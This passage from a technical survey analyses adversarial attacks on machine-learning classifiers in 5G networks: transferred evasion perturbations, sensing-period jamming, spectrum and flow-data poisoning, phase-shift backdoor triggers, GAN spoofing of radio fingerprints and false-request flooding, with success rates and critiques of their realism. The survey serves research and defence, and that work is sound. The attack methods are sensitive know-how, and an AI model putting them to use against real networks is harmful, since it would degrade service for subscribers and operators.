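| Same type, one layer fewer | 35.6% | 58.0% | 9.5% |
| Convolutional instead of recurrent | 48.4% | 77.0% | 1.0% |

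DeepFool is the strongest attack against a known model, but it is weaker than FGSM against every unknown model. It stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is somewhere else. FGSM is cruder, but it pushes every input as far as the budget allows. This makes it less sensitive to differences between the surrogate and the target, so it is the better choice for an attacker who is unsure of the target.

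Zhang, Fu and colleagues found that their spectrum-focused attack weakened similarly when transferred among five modulation classifiers. It reduced accuracy to between 5% and 14% on the model they had computed it for, and to between 26% and 41% on the other four. They computed the perturbations for direct insertion into the receiver's data, which would require malicious software on the receiver.

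Even the attacker in the last row of the table knows which protocols the target distinguishes and has suitable training signals. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler separately tested an attacker that trained on signals received through a different channel. This made little difference against the convolutional network. Against the recurrent network, the attack behaved like those in which the attacker's model had a different layer size or number of layers, and it gained strength more slowly once ε passed 0.15. A real outsider would know neither the target's architecture nor its channel.

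### Late, interrupted and noisy perturbations

In the protocol experiments, a delay of one sample between the perturbation and the signal weakened FGSM considerably, and the damage kept shrinking until the delay reached about 100 samples. The attack then levelled off but remained more damaging than random noise of equal power. This suggests that part of each perturbation works on many signals of the same kind, regardless of how it aligns with them.

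The experiments also covered RML2016.10a, a public dataset of simulated signals that researchers often use to test modulation classifiers. It contains 220,000 windows of 128 I/Q pairs, covering 11 modulations at 20 noise levels. On this dataset, the attack lost most of its strength within ten samples of delay. At ε = 0.001, a perturbation more than ten samples late was about as harmful as plain noise. Larger perturbations lost less of their effect when delayed.

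An attacker who must record a window before responding will be at least one window late. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler simulated this delay by applying perturbations computed for one window to another. On the protocol data, the attack weakened as the gap between the two windows grew, up to about 50 windows. Because those windows start one sample apart, a gap of 50 may represent a delay of only 50 samples, or a tenth of a window. The modulation data is a harsher test because its windows are in random order. A shift of one window weakened the attack, and larger shifts had no further effect.

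Attackers may also transmit intermittently, to save energy or avoid detection. Leaving out up to 50 of the 512 samples in a protocol window barely weakened the attack. Even with 300 samples missing, it did more damage than equivalent noise. The remaining samples were perfectly aligned in these tests, so a short burst can be enough if it is timed correctly, but the tests did not establish whether an attacker could do that.

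The last test varied the noise between attacker and receiver. When the noise was 10 dB below the signal and the perturbation had the same power as the noise, one tenth of the signal's, the modulation classifier's accuracy fell from about 80% to about 40%. An earlier white-box attack, which adapted ε to each input, had reduced accuracy to 0% under the same nominal conditions.

All the channels in this study only add noise. They do not rotate the phase or create echoes, the effects most likely to make a carefully aimed perturbation harmless. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler acknowledge that unmodified attacks may be weaker in a fading channel, where the signal's strength varies, although an attacker close to the receiver would regain some of the lost effectiveness.

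### Training for several attack strengths

They also proposed a defence based on adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with correct labels to the training data. The defender must choose the strength of these attacks. The modulation classifier trained against attacks of strength ε = 0.005 did better than the original against attacks of 0.001 and above, but worse against much weaker ones.

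The defence first uses a recurrent network to estimate the strength of the attack as 0, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005, then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that strength. The estimate was exactly right 72% of the time and within one level nearly 97% of the time. The network recognised 69% of clean signals as clean, so almost a third of them went to a classifier trained for an attack.

Under the strongest attack, accuracy rose from about 10% to about 60%, which is the basis for the paper's claim of an improvement of up to 50%. On clean signals at high SNR, the two-step system scored about 76%, somewhat less than the original network, and the loss was larger between −10 and 10 dB. At ε = 0.001 and high SNR, its accuracy was above 60%. Two alternatives, one that filters the signal through a denoising network and one that averages six classifiers, reached about 50%. The averaging method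 was better between −10 and 5 dB.

The headline gain comes from an attack at ε = 0.005. By the paper's conversion, ε = 0.002 on this dataset corresponds to a perturbation 10 dB below the signal, or a tenth of its power. Power grows with the square of ε, so the perturbation at ε = 0.005 has 6.25 times as much power, or more than 60% of the signal's. Such an attack would be hard to hide, because a network operator would have other ways of noticing a transmitter that strong.

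The defence also works less well against attacks it was not trained on. After training on FGSM, it raised accuracy under DeepFool by only 8%. Training on DeepFool brought the figure to 57% at high SNR, but a defender would need to know which attack to expect. The test was also lenient because, as Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler describe it, the attacker steals the network trained on clean data, and the defender uses that same network to produce the training attacks. They do not report an attack computed against the finished system, in which the attacker could try to fool the estimator and the classifier together.

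### Why not simply jam?

To mislead a classifier with a designed signal, an attacker has to find a gradient, learn a channel and align samples. If the goal is to cut a device off, transmitting noise is the better choice because it needs no model or synchronisation and harms the communication as well as the classifier.

A crafted perturbation has two possible advantages over random noise, and the more obvious is that it needs less power. In the linear example, random changes to N inputs typically moved the score only 1/√N as far as aligned ones, so noise needs √N times the amplitude, and N times the power, to have the same effect. The difference is 24 dB with 128 I/Q pairs (N = 256) and 30 dB with 512 pairs (N = 1,024).

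Those figures are for a linear model, a known target and perfect alignment, and any departure from these conditions reduces the benefit. In Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler's modulation experiments, DeepFool still lowered accuracy by 15% more than noise of similar power when the attacker used the wrong type of network. The advantage disappeared for weak FGSM perturbations that arrived more than ten samples late, so at that power an outsider who can't keep time to within about a microsecond does no better than by sending noise.

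The other advantage is that the victim's connection can keep working, whereas jamming strong enough to confuse the classifier might end a call. Zhang, Fu and colleagues found that when the sender added the perturbation, it caused very few extra bit errors at the intended receiver compared with channel noise. The classifier can therefore be wrong about a call that continues normally, so users have no reason to complain and the operator has no obvious fault to investigate.

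Apruzzese and colleagues tested an attacker who cannot craft perturbations. Their fourth case study uses six modulations from RML2016.10a and compares a deep network with a random forest, a "shallow" model that takes a vote among many decision trees. On unaltered data, the forest was 82% accurate and the deep network 72%. The researchers then increased 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen numbers of the 256 in each window, repeating each test 20 times. As a worst case, a fourth version altered the 25 numbers that mattered most for classification.

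The forest was more robust than the deep network at an SNR of 10 dB, but both failed when the changes were large. The changes ranged from 0.1 to 10 standard deviations of each input. Adding k standard deviations to a fraction q of the inputs takes roughly q·k² times the signal's power. Changing 25 inputs by one standard deviation therefore takes about a tenth of the signal's power. Changing them by ten standard deviations amounts to heavy jamming, since it takes nearly ten times the signal's power, or 39 times with 100 inputs.

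The experiment altered stored numbers and involved no transmission. Changing 25 scattered values by radio without affecting their neighbours would be difficult. The comparison also does not establish that forests resist crafted perturbations, because Apruzzese and colleagues tested only untargeted changes. They found that this forest tolerated random disturbance better than this deep network. FGSM needs a gradient, which a decision tree does not provide, but an attacker could compute a perturbation on a neural network and try it on the forest.

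### Interference during sensing

Attackers can save far more energy by choosing when to transmit than by shaping the waveform. Sagduyu and colleagues simulated this in the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), a US band between 3,550 and 3,700 MHz that commercial networks share with radar. Sensors monitor the band for radar, and a 5G base station may transmit only when the channel is free.

In the simulation, a neural network took 200 measurements of received power as input and labelled the channel idle or busy. Without an attacker, it labelled every idle channel correctly and mislabelled 5.6% of busy ones as idle. The attacker could not see these labels but could detect the acknowledgement that a phone sends after receiving data, so they trained a surrogate model to predict from their own power measurements when an acknowledgement would follow. The surrogate predicted every successful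 transmission, and only 4.5% of the attacker's jamming occurred when no acknowledgement would have followed.

The attacker can either jam the data transmission or transmit during the short sensing period before it, which makes an idle channel look busy and stops the base station from sending. Suppose the data period is nine times as long as the sensing period, and the attacker has enough energy to jam data in 20% of time slots. Jamming data with that energy reduced throughput by 19%, while attacking the sensing period reduced it by 100%. The energy was enough to attack every sensing period, because jamming data in 20% of slots uses an average of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 sensing periods' worth of energy per slot, and attacking every sensing period uses only one.

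The attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient for this evasion attack, because the classifier's only input is signal power and any extra transmission raises it. The simulated attacker was also well placed to predict the base station's decisions, since it was 1,010 metres from the radar and the base station was 1,000 metres from it. An attacker who received a much weaker radar signal would have found those decisions harder to predict.

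The same transmissions can cause longer-lasting harm if the network retrains its model, an attack known as spectrum poisoning. Suppose the base station classifies a channel as idle, transmits and receives no acknowledgement. It records the prediction as wrong and saves the example for retraining. The example has a false label if the attacker jammed the data on an idle channel, or corrupted measurements if the attacker transmitted during sensing. After retraining on enough such examples, the model makes mistakes even when the attacker isn't transmitting. Shi, Erpek and colleagues described an early version in *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018).

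An attacker can poison training data in this way without access to the operator's computers, provided the system learns from what happens on the air. A slice classifier would have the same weakness if it labelled its own training data by whether each connection met its delay target, because interference can make a connection miss that target.

### Trojan signals

The backdoor attack described in the background section is also called a Trojan attack. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu proposed one for radio in 2019 that uses a small phase shift as its trigger. The attacker needs to alter and relabel only a few training signals, and the model stays accurate on signals without the shift.

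Rotating the phase by an angle θ turns each I/Q pair into

I′ = I·cos θ − Q·sin θ
Q′ = I·sin θ + Q·cos θ

Rotating the I/Q samples leaves their amplitude √(I² + Q²) unchanged, so checking signal power does not reveal the change. A 10-degree rotation changes the samples by an amount equal to about 3% of the signal's power. The defender's best chance is to examine the training set, where the poisoned examples share an unusual feature and may form a cluster or appear as outliers.

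The channel also hinders this attack because it adds its own rotation, so a signal sent with a 10-degree shift may arrive with almost any phase. Many receivers estimate and undo this rotation, which may also remove the trigger if it is a constant shift. The attacker also needs access to the training data to insert the signals and change their labels. Apruzzese and colleagues consider such direct access unlikely in critical networks. It is more plausible where an operator trains on a public dataset or buys a finished model from a supplier.

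### From radio labels to slice labels

The classifiers attacked in these experiments identify modulations or protocols, or tell idle channels from busy ones. None of them outputs a slice, and all the tests used simulated or stored signals. Whether the results apply to slice classifiers depends on what input those classifiers use.

A wrong modulation label would not by itself move a user to another slice. The base station selects the modulation for each transmission based on the quality of the radio link, so a video call and a meter reading may use the same one. It also does not need a classifier to identify a modulation it selected. Modulation classifiers are more useful to eavesdroppers and to receivers that monitor other people's signals, as are protocol classifiers in shared bands. A protocol classifier's "5G" label does not distinguish between eMBB, URLLC and mMTC.

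A slice classifier that did read I/Q samples or spectrograms would share the weakness of the models above. It would have to pick up cues that emerge over milliseconds or seconds, such as how often a device transmits and how much of the band it uses. An attacker could imitate or hide these cues with plain bursts of energy, without timing the bursts to the exact sample. How much power this would take is an open question.

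Classifiers such as TRACTOR take KPMs as input, which a radio attacker can change only indirectly. Each KPM report covers 250 milliseconds, or five million samples at 20 million samples a second, and averaging removes any fine structure in δ. Interference that degrades the link would still change the KPMs, since the base station would report poorer signal quality, lower bit rates and longer queues. The effect on the classifier therefore depends on the amount and timing of the interference, and a crafted waveform may have no advantage over noise.

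A direct test would replay traffic from known slices through a base station, add interference from a separate transmitter over a real channel, and record how often the slice label changes. It would also need to repeat every run with noise of equal power and check whether the victim's connection survived.

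## Forged devices and false slice requests

An attacker who wants a slice's resources can imitate a device that already has access, or send the base station false requests. Researchers simulated both attacks on 5G slicing in 2021. The imitation misleads a classifier that recognises devices, and the false requests exploit a learning agent that allocates resource blocks. Either attack could take capacity from a slice's real users without changing a slice label.

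### Recognising a device by its signal

No two radios have exactly the same hardware, even in phones of the same model. One phone's oscillator may run slightly fast, which shifts its carrier frequency, while another may amplify I samples a little more than Q samples. These flaws give each device a radio-frequency (RF) fingerprint. In physical-layer authentication, a receiver checks this fingerprint to decide which device is transmitting.

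In the design that Sagduyu and colleagues attacked, the base station makes this check before it provides a slice. It records I/Q samples of the device's signal, and a neural network with 400 inputs labels them as coming from the expected device or not. The researchers trained the network on 500 simulated samples and tested it on another 500. It made no errors at any of three noise levels.

The test was easy, however, because the other signals were random and did not come from a second phone. A classifier could pass it by learning what a 5G signal looks like, without learning to tell one device from another.

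### How the attacker learns to forge a signal

The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. A generator produces forgeries, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real samples. Both usually run on one computer, but here the attacker splits them between two radios:

1. The attacker's receiver records signals from the real device and from the attacker's transmitter. The transmitter flags its own signals so that the receiver can label them.
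2. The receiver trains the discriminator to separate the two sources and sends its decisions to the transmitter.
3. The transmitter adjusts the generator so that more of its signals pass as real, then sends a new batch.
4. The radios repeat these steps until the two networks settle. The transmitter then sends generated signals to the base station.

Let x be a real signal and G(z) a signal that the generator makes from random numbers z. The discriminator's output D is its estimate of the probability that a signal is real. In the standard form of this training, the two networks compete over

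V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E is an average over many signals. The receiver adjusts D to raise V, and the transmitter adjusts G to lower it. If the discriminator gives real signals 0.9 and forgeries 0.1, V is 2 × ln 0.9 = −0.21. Once it can do no better than 0.5 for everything, V has fallen to 2 × ln 0.5 = −1.39.

The forgeries reach the attacker's receiver by radio, so the generator can learn to compensate for its own hardware and channel without measuring either. This helps only if the attacker's receiver receives roughly the same signal as the base station.

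The method dates from *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing* (2019). *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2020) extended it to several antennas. In this design, the receiver returns one bit for each signal, marking it as real or forged. A generator normally learns from the discriminator's gradient, and the paper does not explain how one bit can replace it. *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack* (Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric, 2020) instead used reinforcement learning, which suits such sparse feedback. The impersonator distorts its signal and learns from whether the authenticator accepts it.

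### Success rates and the attacker's position

The GAN's forgeries fooled the simulated 5G classifier 60.6% of the time at an SNR of −3 dB, 66.6% at 0 dB and 90.0% at 3 dB. Sagduyu and colleagues argue that replaying a recorded signal could not do as well, but they did not test this. In the 2020 simulation, which used a simpler signal and one antenna per radio, random signals passed 7.9% of the time, replayed signals 36.2% and GAN forgeries 76.2%.

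Shi and colleagues also varied the position of the attacker's transmitter. The target receiver was 10 units from the real device and 0.1 units from the attacker's receiver. The table shows the results.

| Transmitter's distance from the real device | GAN trained at this position | GAN trained at 10 units, then moved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.6% | not tested |
| 10 | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| 11 | not tested | 65.2% |
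| 15 | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 | 54.6% | 56.2% |

Moving the transmitter by one unit after training lowered the attack's success rate by 11 percentage points. With the attacker's receiver placed up to 10 units from the target, the success rate ranged from 60.6% to 97.8% and did not fall steadily with distance. Using four antennas on the attacker's transmitter raised the rate to 100%. When each receiver had four antennas and the attacker transmitted with only one, the rate fell to 62.0%.

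These figures depend heavily on a simple simulation, in which the device's fingerprint is a constant phase shift and the channel adds another. The receiver observes only the sum of the two, so a forgery can succeed without copying anything specific to the device's hardware. The 5G test varied the noise but not the attacker's position.

Both studies also counted an attack as successful once the classifier accepted the signal, but to obtain service, an attacker must send a message that the base station can decode.

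### Forged fingerprints on real radios

*Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) describes an attack that copies a device's fingerprint onto new messages. The attacker records a transmission from the target device, and a neural network estimates eight of its properties, including frequency offset and I/Q imbalance. Software then encodes a message of the attacker's choice in a signal with the same properties. The attacker needs no access to the victim's receiver or classifier.

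They tested this on 31 Bluetooth boards. When they fed the forgeries directly into a classifier trained on 12 devices, it identified the signal as the intended target more than 97% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. With all 31 devices, the two versions of the attack succeeded 39.6% and 50.3% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. The classifier could only output one of the known devices, so it could not reject a signal as unfamiliar.

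The researchers also transmitted the forgeries over distances of 1.5 to 7 metres. Success fell as the received signal weakened, but correcting for the attacker's own hardware raised it by up to 20%. Classifiers that used the change in phase between samples were the hardest to fool.

The same experiments give a reason to doubt older attacks that rely on a helper receiver. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes an attack of this type that replaces the GAN with another kind of generative network. In Albousayri and Hamdaoui's tests, it did very well with full access to the victim's classifier but failed without that access. The 2021 attack has a similar design and might also fail without full access. However, Bluetooth signals are much simpler than 5G signals, so these rates do not apply to a base station.

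### False requests for resource blocks

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) simulates a base station with 11 resource blocks and three real devices. Each request has a required data rate, a deadline, a duration and a priority weight from 1 to 5. A served request holds its blocks for one to ten slots of 0.23 milliseconds each.

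The target is an allocation agent that chooses which requests to serve, not a traffic classifier. The false requests look like valid demand, and the agent serves them because doing so earns reward. The attacker trains a second agent to learn which requests will succeed.

| | Allocation agent | Attacker's agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Free blocks, transmit power and processing power | Free blocks, estimated by sensing the spectrum |
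| Action | Assign resources to a request | Choose how many blocks to request, or send nothing |
| Reward | Weight of each request served | Number of false requests served, or their total weight |

Both agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-term value Q of each action a in each state s. After an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the standard update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

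Here η is the learning rate, γ sets how much future reward counts, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The attacker's table serves as a surrogate for the allocation agent, since it records which requests that agent tends to accept. The attacker has to weigh the size of each request, because a large one may fail and a small one leaves blocks free for others.

The attacker sent requests at the same rate as each real device, one every two slots on average. Shi and Sagduyu compared the learned attack with one that requested a random number of blocks and one that always requested a single block. The table shows the reward from real requests over the last 1,000 slots and the loss calculated from that reward.

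| Attack | Reward from real requests | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,783 | – |
| Random number of blocks | 1,630 | 9% |
| One block per request | 614 | 66% |
| Learned | 523 | 71% |

Learning increased the loss by only five percentage points over single-block requests. Much of the damage came from claiming the highest priority in every false request. When the attacker spread the priority weights evenly from 1 to 5 to avoid detection, the loss fell to 35%. A network that set priorities by subscription would remove much of this advantage.

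A first-come-first-served scheme, which ignores weights, lost 70% of its real reward, so the agent's use of learning was not the main weakness either. The false requests also demanded the minimum transmit and processing power, so they could probably fit when real requests could not.

The simulated cell was overloaded even without an attack. Three devices each sent a request every two slots, with an average weight of 3, for a total weight of about 4,500 over 1,000 slots, and the agent could serve only 40% of that. A cell with spare capacity might lose less. The attack was also weaker at lower rates, reducing real reward by 11% when it sent one false request every ten slots.

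### What 5G authentication already prevents

5G verifies a subscriber's identity with a long-term secret key rather than a radio fingerprint. *Integrity Under Siege* (Xu, Loscri and Rouvoy, 2025) describes the standard procedure, 5G-AKA, in which the device and network use this key to authenticate each other and derive session keys. The device uses a session key to add a code to its signalling messages, and the core network checks that the code matches the content. The standards require this integrity protection but make encryption optional.

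A forged waveform can pass a fingerprint check, but it does not prove that the sender has the secret key. The GAN attack therefore gives access to a slice only if the network accepts a fingerprint in place of 5G-AKA or the attacker also has the key. If the network uses the fingerprint as an additional check, for example against copied SIM cards, the attack defeats only that check.

Authentication protects less against flooding, because a subscriber with a valid SIM card can create excessive demand. The attacker in the simulation appears to be such a subscriber. In a log published by Xu and colleagues, one registration takes about a quarter of a second, or more than 1,000 of Shi and Sagduyu's time slots. The rapid simulated requests therefore resemble demands for data on an existing connection more than attempts to join a slice.

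More recent work studies attackers already admitted to the network. In *FlyBlind* (2026), rogue devices join one slice of a 5G testbed normally and send short bursts that compete with a simulated drone's traffic on another slice. Neither slice has a guaranteed minimum share of the uplink in the attacked configuration. *Slice Isolation-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a flood used to test whether congestion in one slice spreads to its neighbours. The flood uses packet headers captured between the base station and the core, so the attacker needs more than a phone. Neither attack needs a learned model.

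The slice request is briefly unprotected. A device sends its first registration request before any session key exists, so it repeats the request later with integrity protection, and the core uses the repeated request to choose the slice. Xu and colleagues built an emulated rogue base station that alters this repeated request. When the station deleted the part of the slice code that distinguishes slices of the same type, the core assigned the default slice and logged no error about the change.

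To get an altered slice request accepted in a real network, an attacker would need the integrity key. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker can derive it from values visible over the air, but the derivation also requires secret keys, and they do not show how to obtain them. Their experiment shows what happens if the core accepts an altered request, but not that an outsider could get one accepted.

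### Detecting forged traffic slice by slice

Ganiuly and Bolatbek tried to detect forgery from network traffic. On a four-computer testbed with emulated devices, they forged subscriber identities and network addresses and replayed recorded traffic with altered timing. The resulting dataset has 13,896 flow records, about 20% of them forged. They trained two simple models for each slice to label flows as genuine or forged.

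| Slice | Logistic regression accuracy | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| eMBB | 94% | 96% |
| URLLC | 92% | 95% |
| mMTC | 90% | 93% |

A model that labeled every flow genuine would score about 80%. Training a separate model for each slice improved the F1 score, which penalizes both missed forgeries and false alarms, by 3–5% over one model for all slices. Ganiuly and Bolatbek attribute this to eMBB traffic dominating the combined data. Classification took 150 to 180 milliseconds after each two-second window.

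The error rates would be a problem where forgery is rare. Ganiuly and Bolatbek report only that the models wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of genuine flows and missed fewer than 6% of forged ones. If the models flagged just 1% of genuine flows and one flow in 1,000 were forged, a million flows would produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 correct ones.

The forgeries were also fairly crude. They did not defeat 5G authentication, and randomness in the identifiers was the most useful feature for detecting them. An attacker who used a single stolen identity and copied its normal timing would probably be harder to detect, but no attacker in the tests adapted to the models.

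The detector also depends on correct slice assignment. It selects a model by the slice identifier attached to the traffic, so a flow on the wrong slice would go to a model trained on a different service. Ganiuly and Bolatbek leave cross-slice attacks to future work.

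## Traffic altered by an attacker's own devices

A subscriber can change flow records and KPMs by changing how much a phone sends and when, without a forged identity or a special transmitter. A myopic attacker can control only the volume and timing of this traffic.

### What a phone can change

A phone can add bytes to a packet, send extra packets or delay a packet. It is harder to shrink packets, send fewer of them or send them earlier. Smaller packets mean more of them, since the same data still has to go out, and no packet can leave before the application has produced its contents. The phone also controls only the uplink, while the server sets the size and timing of downlink packets.

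Apruzzese and colleagues attacked a classifier with 13 inputs in their network-slicing case study. The table groups those inputs by what the researchers assume an attacker's device can do.

| Inputs from the flow record | Effect of the attacker's changes |
|---|---|
| Total packets, total bytes | Change on purpose |
| Duration, bytes sent, bytes received | Change as a side effect |
| Address types, port types, type-of-service fields, direction, connection state | Stay the same |

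Padding can change how the monitoring software divides packets between records, which changes the records' durations. The server may also respond slightly differently to the altered packets.

The last row partly reflects a modelling choice, because a phone can normally pick its own port number. Sadeghzadeh, Jalili and Shiravi (2020), in *Adversarial Network Traffic*, reduced one packet classifier's accuracy from 88% to 72% by randomising port numbers, without adding any bytes. However, a client usually cannot change the server's port, which is a better indicator of the service.

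### Six padded devices on a campus network

In the case study, a hypothetical operator gives active connections, such as a person browsing the web, a more important slice than passive ones, such as automatic update checks. A random forest labels each flow record as active or passive.

The data comes from CTU13, a set of recordings made on a large university campus for botnet research, and is not 5G traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues removed the malicious traffic and used eight of the recordings, training and testing a separate forest on each. On average, the forests had an accuracy of 0.99 and an F1 score of 0.81 for active flows. The F1 score is more informative because over 95% of the flows are passive, so a model that labelled every flow passive would have an accuracy above 0.95.

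Apruzzese and colleagues assume that the attacker owns six devices, which they put at about 5% of the internal hosts, although six of the almost 300 hosts they count is about 2%. They appended between 0 and 300 random bytes to each packet that these devices sent, corrected the checksums, preserved the handshake that opens a TCP connection and discarded inconsistent packets. They then used software to rebuild the flow records from the altered recordings. If every padding length is equally likely, the average is 150 bytes, which adds 11% to a 1,350-byte packet but more than triples the size of a 64-byte message.

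The classifier's performance fell slightly on three devices and sharply on the other three, possibly because a decision tree compares inputs with fixed thresholds. If a tree treats flows above 2,000 bytes as active, for example, padding one packet can push a passive 1,900-byte flow over the threshold, while a three-packet, 500-byte flow stays well below it. An attacker with more devices could expect more of them to succeed.

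Apruzzese and colleagues argue that wrong labels would affect the whole network, since the operator uses these labels to allocate resources. Their experiment stopped once the classifier had labeled the traffic and did not include the slicing step, so the results do not show how much service anyone would lose.

An attacker's guesses about which features to alter can also fail. In another case study, a random forest predicted the quality of a device's radio channel from synthetic 5G reports. Raising the packet count or the byte count alone had no effect, but raising both reduced accuracy, and small increases reduced it more than large ones.

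The attack failed against a copy of DeepSlice, the model trained on a table of service attributes. Apruzzese and colleagues assumed that a subscriber could influence only the hour and day of a request, and no combination of the two changed a label. The inputs that affected the label, such as the packet delay budget, came from the operator. A network that let devices declare those values would lose this protection.

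### Poisoning through routine retraining

Apruzzese and colleagues also simulated retraining on the attacker's traffic. They replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the six devices' training flows with padded versions, retrained the forest each time and tested it on the unaltered test data, which came from the whole campus.

Performance across the network began to fall once at least half of the attacker's flows were replaced with padded ones. The attacker's six devices supplied at most about 5% of the data, so half of their flows is roughly 2.5% of the training set. A real attacker could reach the 50% level by padding all of its traffic from halfway through the operator's data collection period.

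The padded flows went through the same labelling procedure as the originals, so the attack did not rely on false labels. An operator without reliable labels might be more exposed. If it labelled new traffic with its current classifier, any padded flows the classifier got wrong would enter the next training set with the wrong label.

Defensive distillation was the only countermeasure in this case study. It trains a second model on the first model's probabilities instead of plain labels, to try to make the second model less sensitive to small changes. It stopped neither the evasion nor the poisoning, though Apruzzese and colleagues say it slightly improved accuracy on clean data. They report the original model's accuracy as 0.97 times the distilled model's, which cannot be right if the original accuracy was 0.99, because the distilled model would then score 1.02. The ratio may refer to the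 F1 score, which would have risen from 0.81 to about 0.84.

Random padding is a crude way to poison a model. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) describes a backdoor attack that works at low poisoning rates and leaves the labels of the training flows correct. According to the paper, poisoning flow data is often very difficult because many of the values in a record constrain one another.

### Perturbations prepared in advance

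An attacker who knows the classifier can do better than random padding. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used universal perturbations, one for each type of traffic. They point out that an attacker can't compute a separate change for each connection, because neither end knows the whole flow when it starts. In a call or a chat, for example, the later packets depend on what people have yet to say.

They built three versions for neural networks that read different inputs:

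- For a classifier that reads the bytes of a single packet, the attacker adds padding to the packet's contents.
- For one that reads the contents of the first ten packets, the attacker inserts a dummy packet with chosen contents.
- For one that reads the sizes or timing of the first 100 packets, the attacker adds dummy packets with chosen sizes or delays to the end of a burst, which is a run of packets in one direction.

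In each case, the attacker starts with a perturbation ξ, inserts it into a batch of 128 recorded packets or flows and updates it by

ξ ← clip(ξ + ε∇L)

In this white-box attack, L is the loss over the batch, ∇L is its gradient with respect to ξ, and ε sets the size of each step. Clipping keeps the values within the range that the traffic allows.

The tests used ISCXVPN2016, a public dataset covering chat, email, file transfer, streaming, torrents and internet calls. The table compares crafted changes with random ones.

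| Classifier's input | Accuracy on unaltered traffic | Change | Accuracy, crafted | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes of one packet, with header | 88.1% | Padding at the end, 50% more data | 27.8% | 67.8% or more |
| Contents of ten packets, without headers | 80.6% | One dummy packet with 10 bytes | 46.9% | 58.6% |
| Sizes of 100 packets | 76.2% | One dummy packet | 49.6% | 56.1% |
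| Sizes of 100 packets | 76.2% | 15 dummy packets | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| Timing of 100 packets | 76.5% | One dummy packet | 58.8% | 60.1% |

The random changes matter most for an outsider, who has no access to the classifier's gradient. Adding one dummy packet of random size lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, and crafting the size lowered it by only another 6 or 7. The dummy packet's position may explain much of this, because these classifiers rely on each packet's place in the sequence, and an extra packet near the start shifts all the later ones by one.

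Crafting helped far more when the attacker could add more data. With 500 bytes in the dummy packet, accuracy fell to 1.4% for a version of the ten-packet classifier that also used headers. With 5% more data, crafted padding reduced the single-packet classifier's accuracy to 28.0% when placed at the start of a packet, but only to 60.5% when placed at the end.

The timing attack is less practical for a phone than it appears in the table. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues added those dummy packets to traffic from the server, so a subscriber would need the server's cooperation. They also had to limit each dummy packet's delay to between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds. The dataset allows gaps of up to 180 seconds, so without the limit ten dummy packets could have made a flow half an hour longer. With it, ten packets add at most one second, which is tolerable for a download but would be noticeable on a call.

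These results are from 2020 and cover one family of neural networks, and the classifiers were only moderately accurate to begin with. Later work has tested harder conditions, in which the attacker must shape traffic as it is sent.

### The limits of live traffic

A padded traffic recording can pass every format check and still fail on a live connection. If a phone appends random bytes to the data in a TCP connection, the server receives them as part of the message. This would probably break an encrypted connection, because the server could not interpret the extra bytes. Some protocols, including TLS 1.3, allow padding that the receiver discards. Without such support, the attacker needs a program at the receiving end to remove the padding.

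*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) disguises traffic from a blocked application as traffic from one particular allowed application, to get past a censor's classifier. A program on the user's device shapes outgoing packets, and a relay beyond the censor shapes the replies. Both may only pad or delay packets, within limits on packet size, bandwidth and delay. They cannot change the number, order or direction of packets. The system learns from surrogate classifiers and never queries the censor's.

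The classifier reads up to the first 30 packets. Wu and colleagues tested their system under two conditions. In one, it had access to all of these packets before changing any, which is impossible on a live connection. In the other, it had to finalize each change before receiving the next packet. The table shows how often, on average, the disguised traffic received the intended label.

| Dataset | Whole window known | Packet by packet | Best competing method, packet by packet |
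|---|---|---|---|
| VANT | 82.0% | 33.2% | 15.5% |
| UTMobileNet | 81.8% | 5.6% | 4.1% |

Most of the success comes from knowing future packets, and on the second dataset nearly all of it does. Many earlier attacks assume access to the complete flow, so their success rates may overstate the danger to a live network by a similar amount. However, targeted evasion is difficult, and an attacker who would accept any wrong label should succeed more often.

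Packet-by-packet shaping on VANT added 3.0% to the data sent, compared with 19.8% for the competing method. When the shaped traffic needed more capacity than the link had, packets were lost. This matters in a mobile network because a device that pads its traffic also has to obtain the resource blocks to carry it.

Retraining the classifier made the attack less successful, but after four rounds in which both sides retrained, 43.5% of the disguised flows still received the label the attacker intended. In that test the attacker knew the whole window, so a live attacker would probably succeed less often.

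Wu and colleagues attacked classifiers used for censorship, not network slicing. A subscriber could copy their setup by renting a server as the relay, but a phone alone can shape only the traffic it sends.

In network slicing, padding can also change what the traffic needs. A meter reading padded to the size of a video stream uses as much capacity as a video stream, so a network that assigns it to the eMBB slice has arguably made no mistake. The padded traffic is an adversarial example only if the correct label depends on something padding doesn't change, such as the application or whether a person is using it. The active and passive labels in the campus experiment meet this condition. Labels based on data rate may not, although an attacker can still waste capacity by sending junk traffic.

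### Evading intrusion detection within a slice

An attacker wants an intrusion detector to label malicious traffic as benign. An operator could run a separate detector for each slice, or run a single detector and evaluate it on each slice's traffic separately. An August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed takes the second approach.

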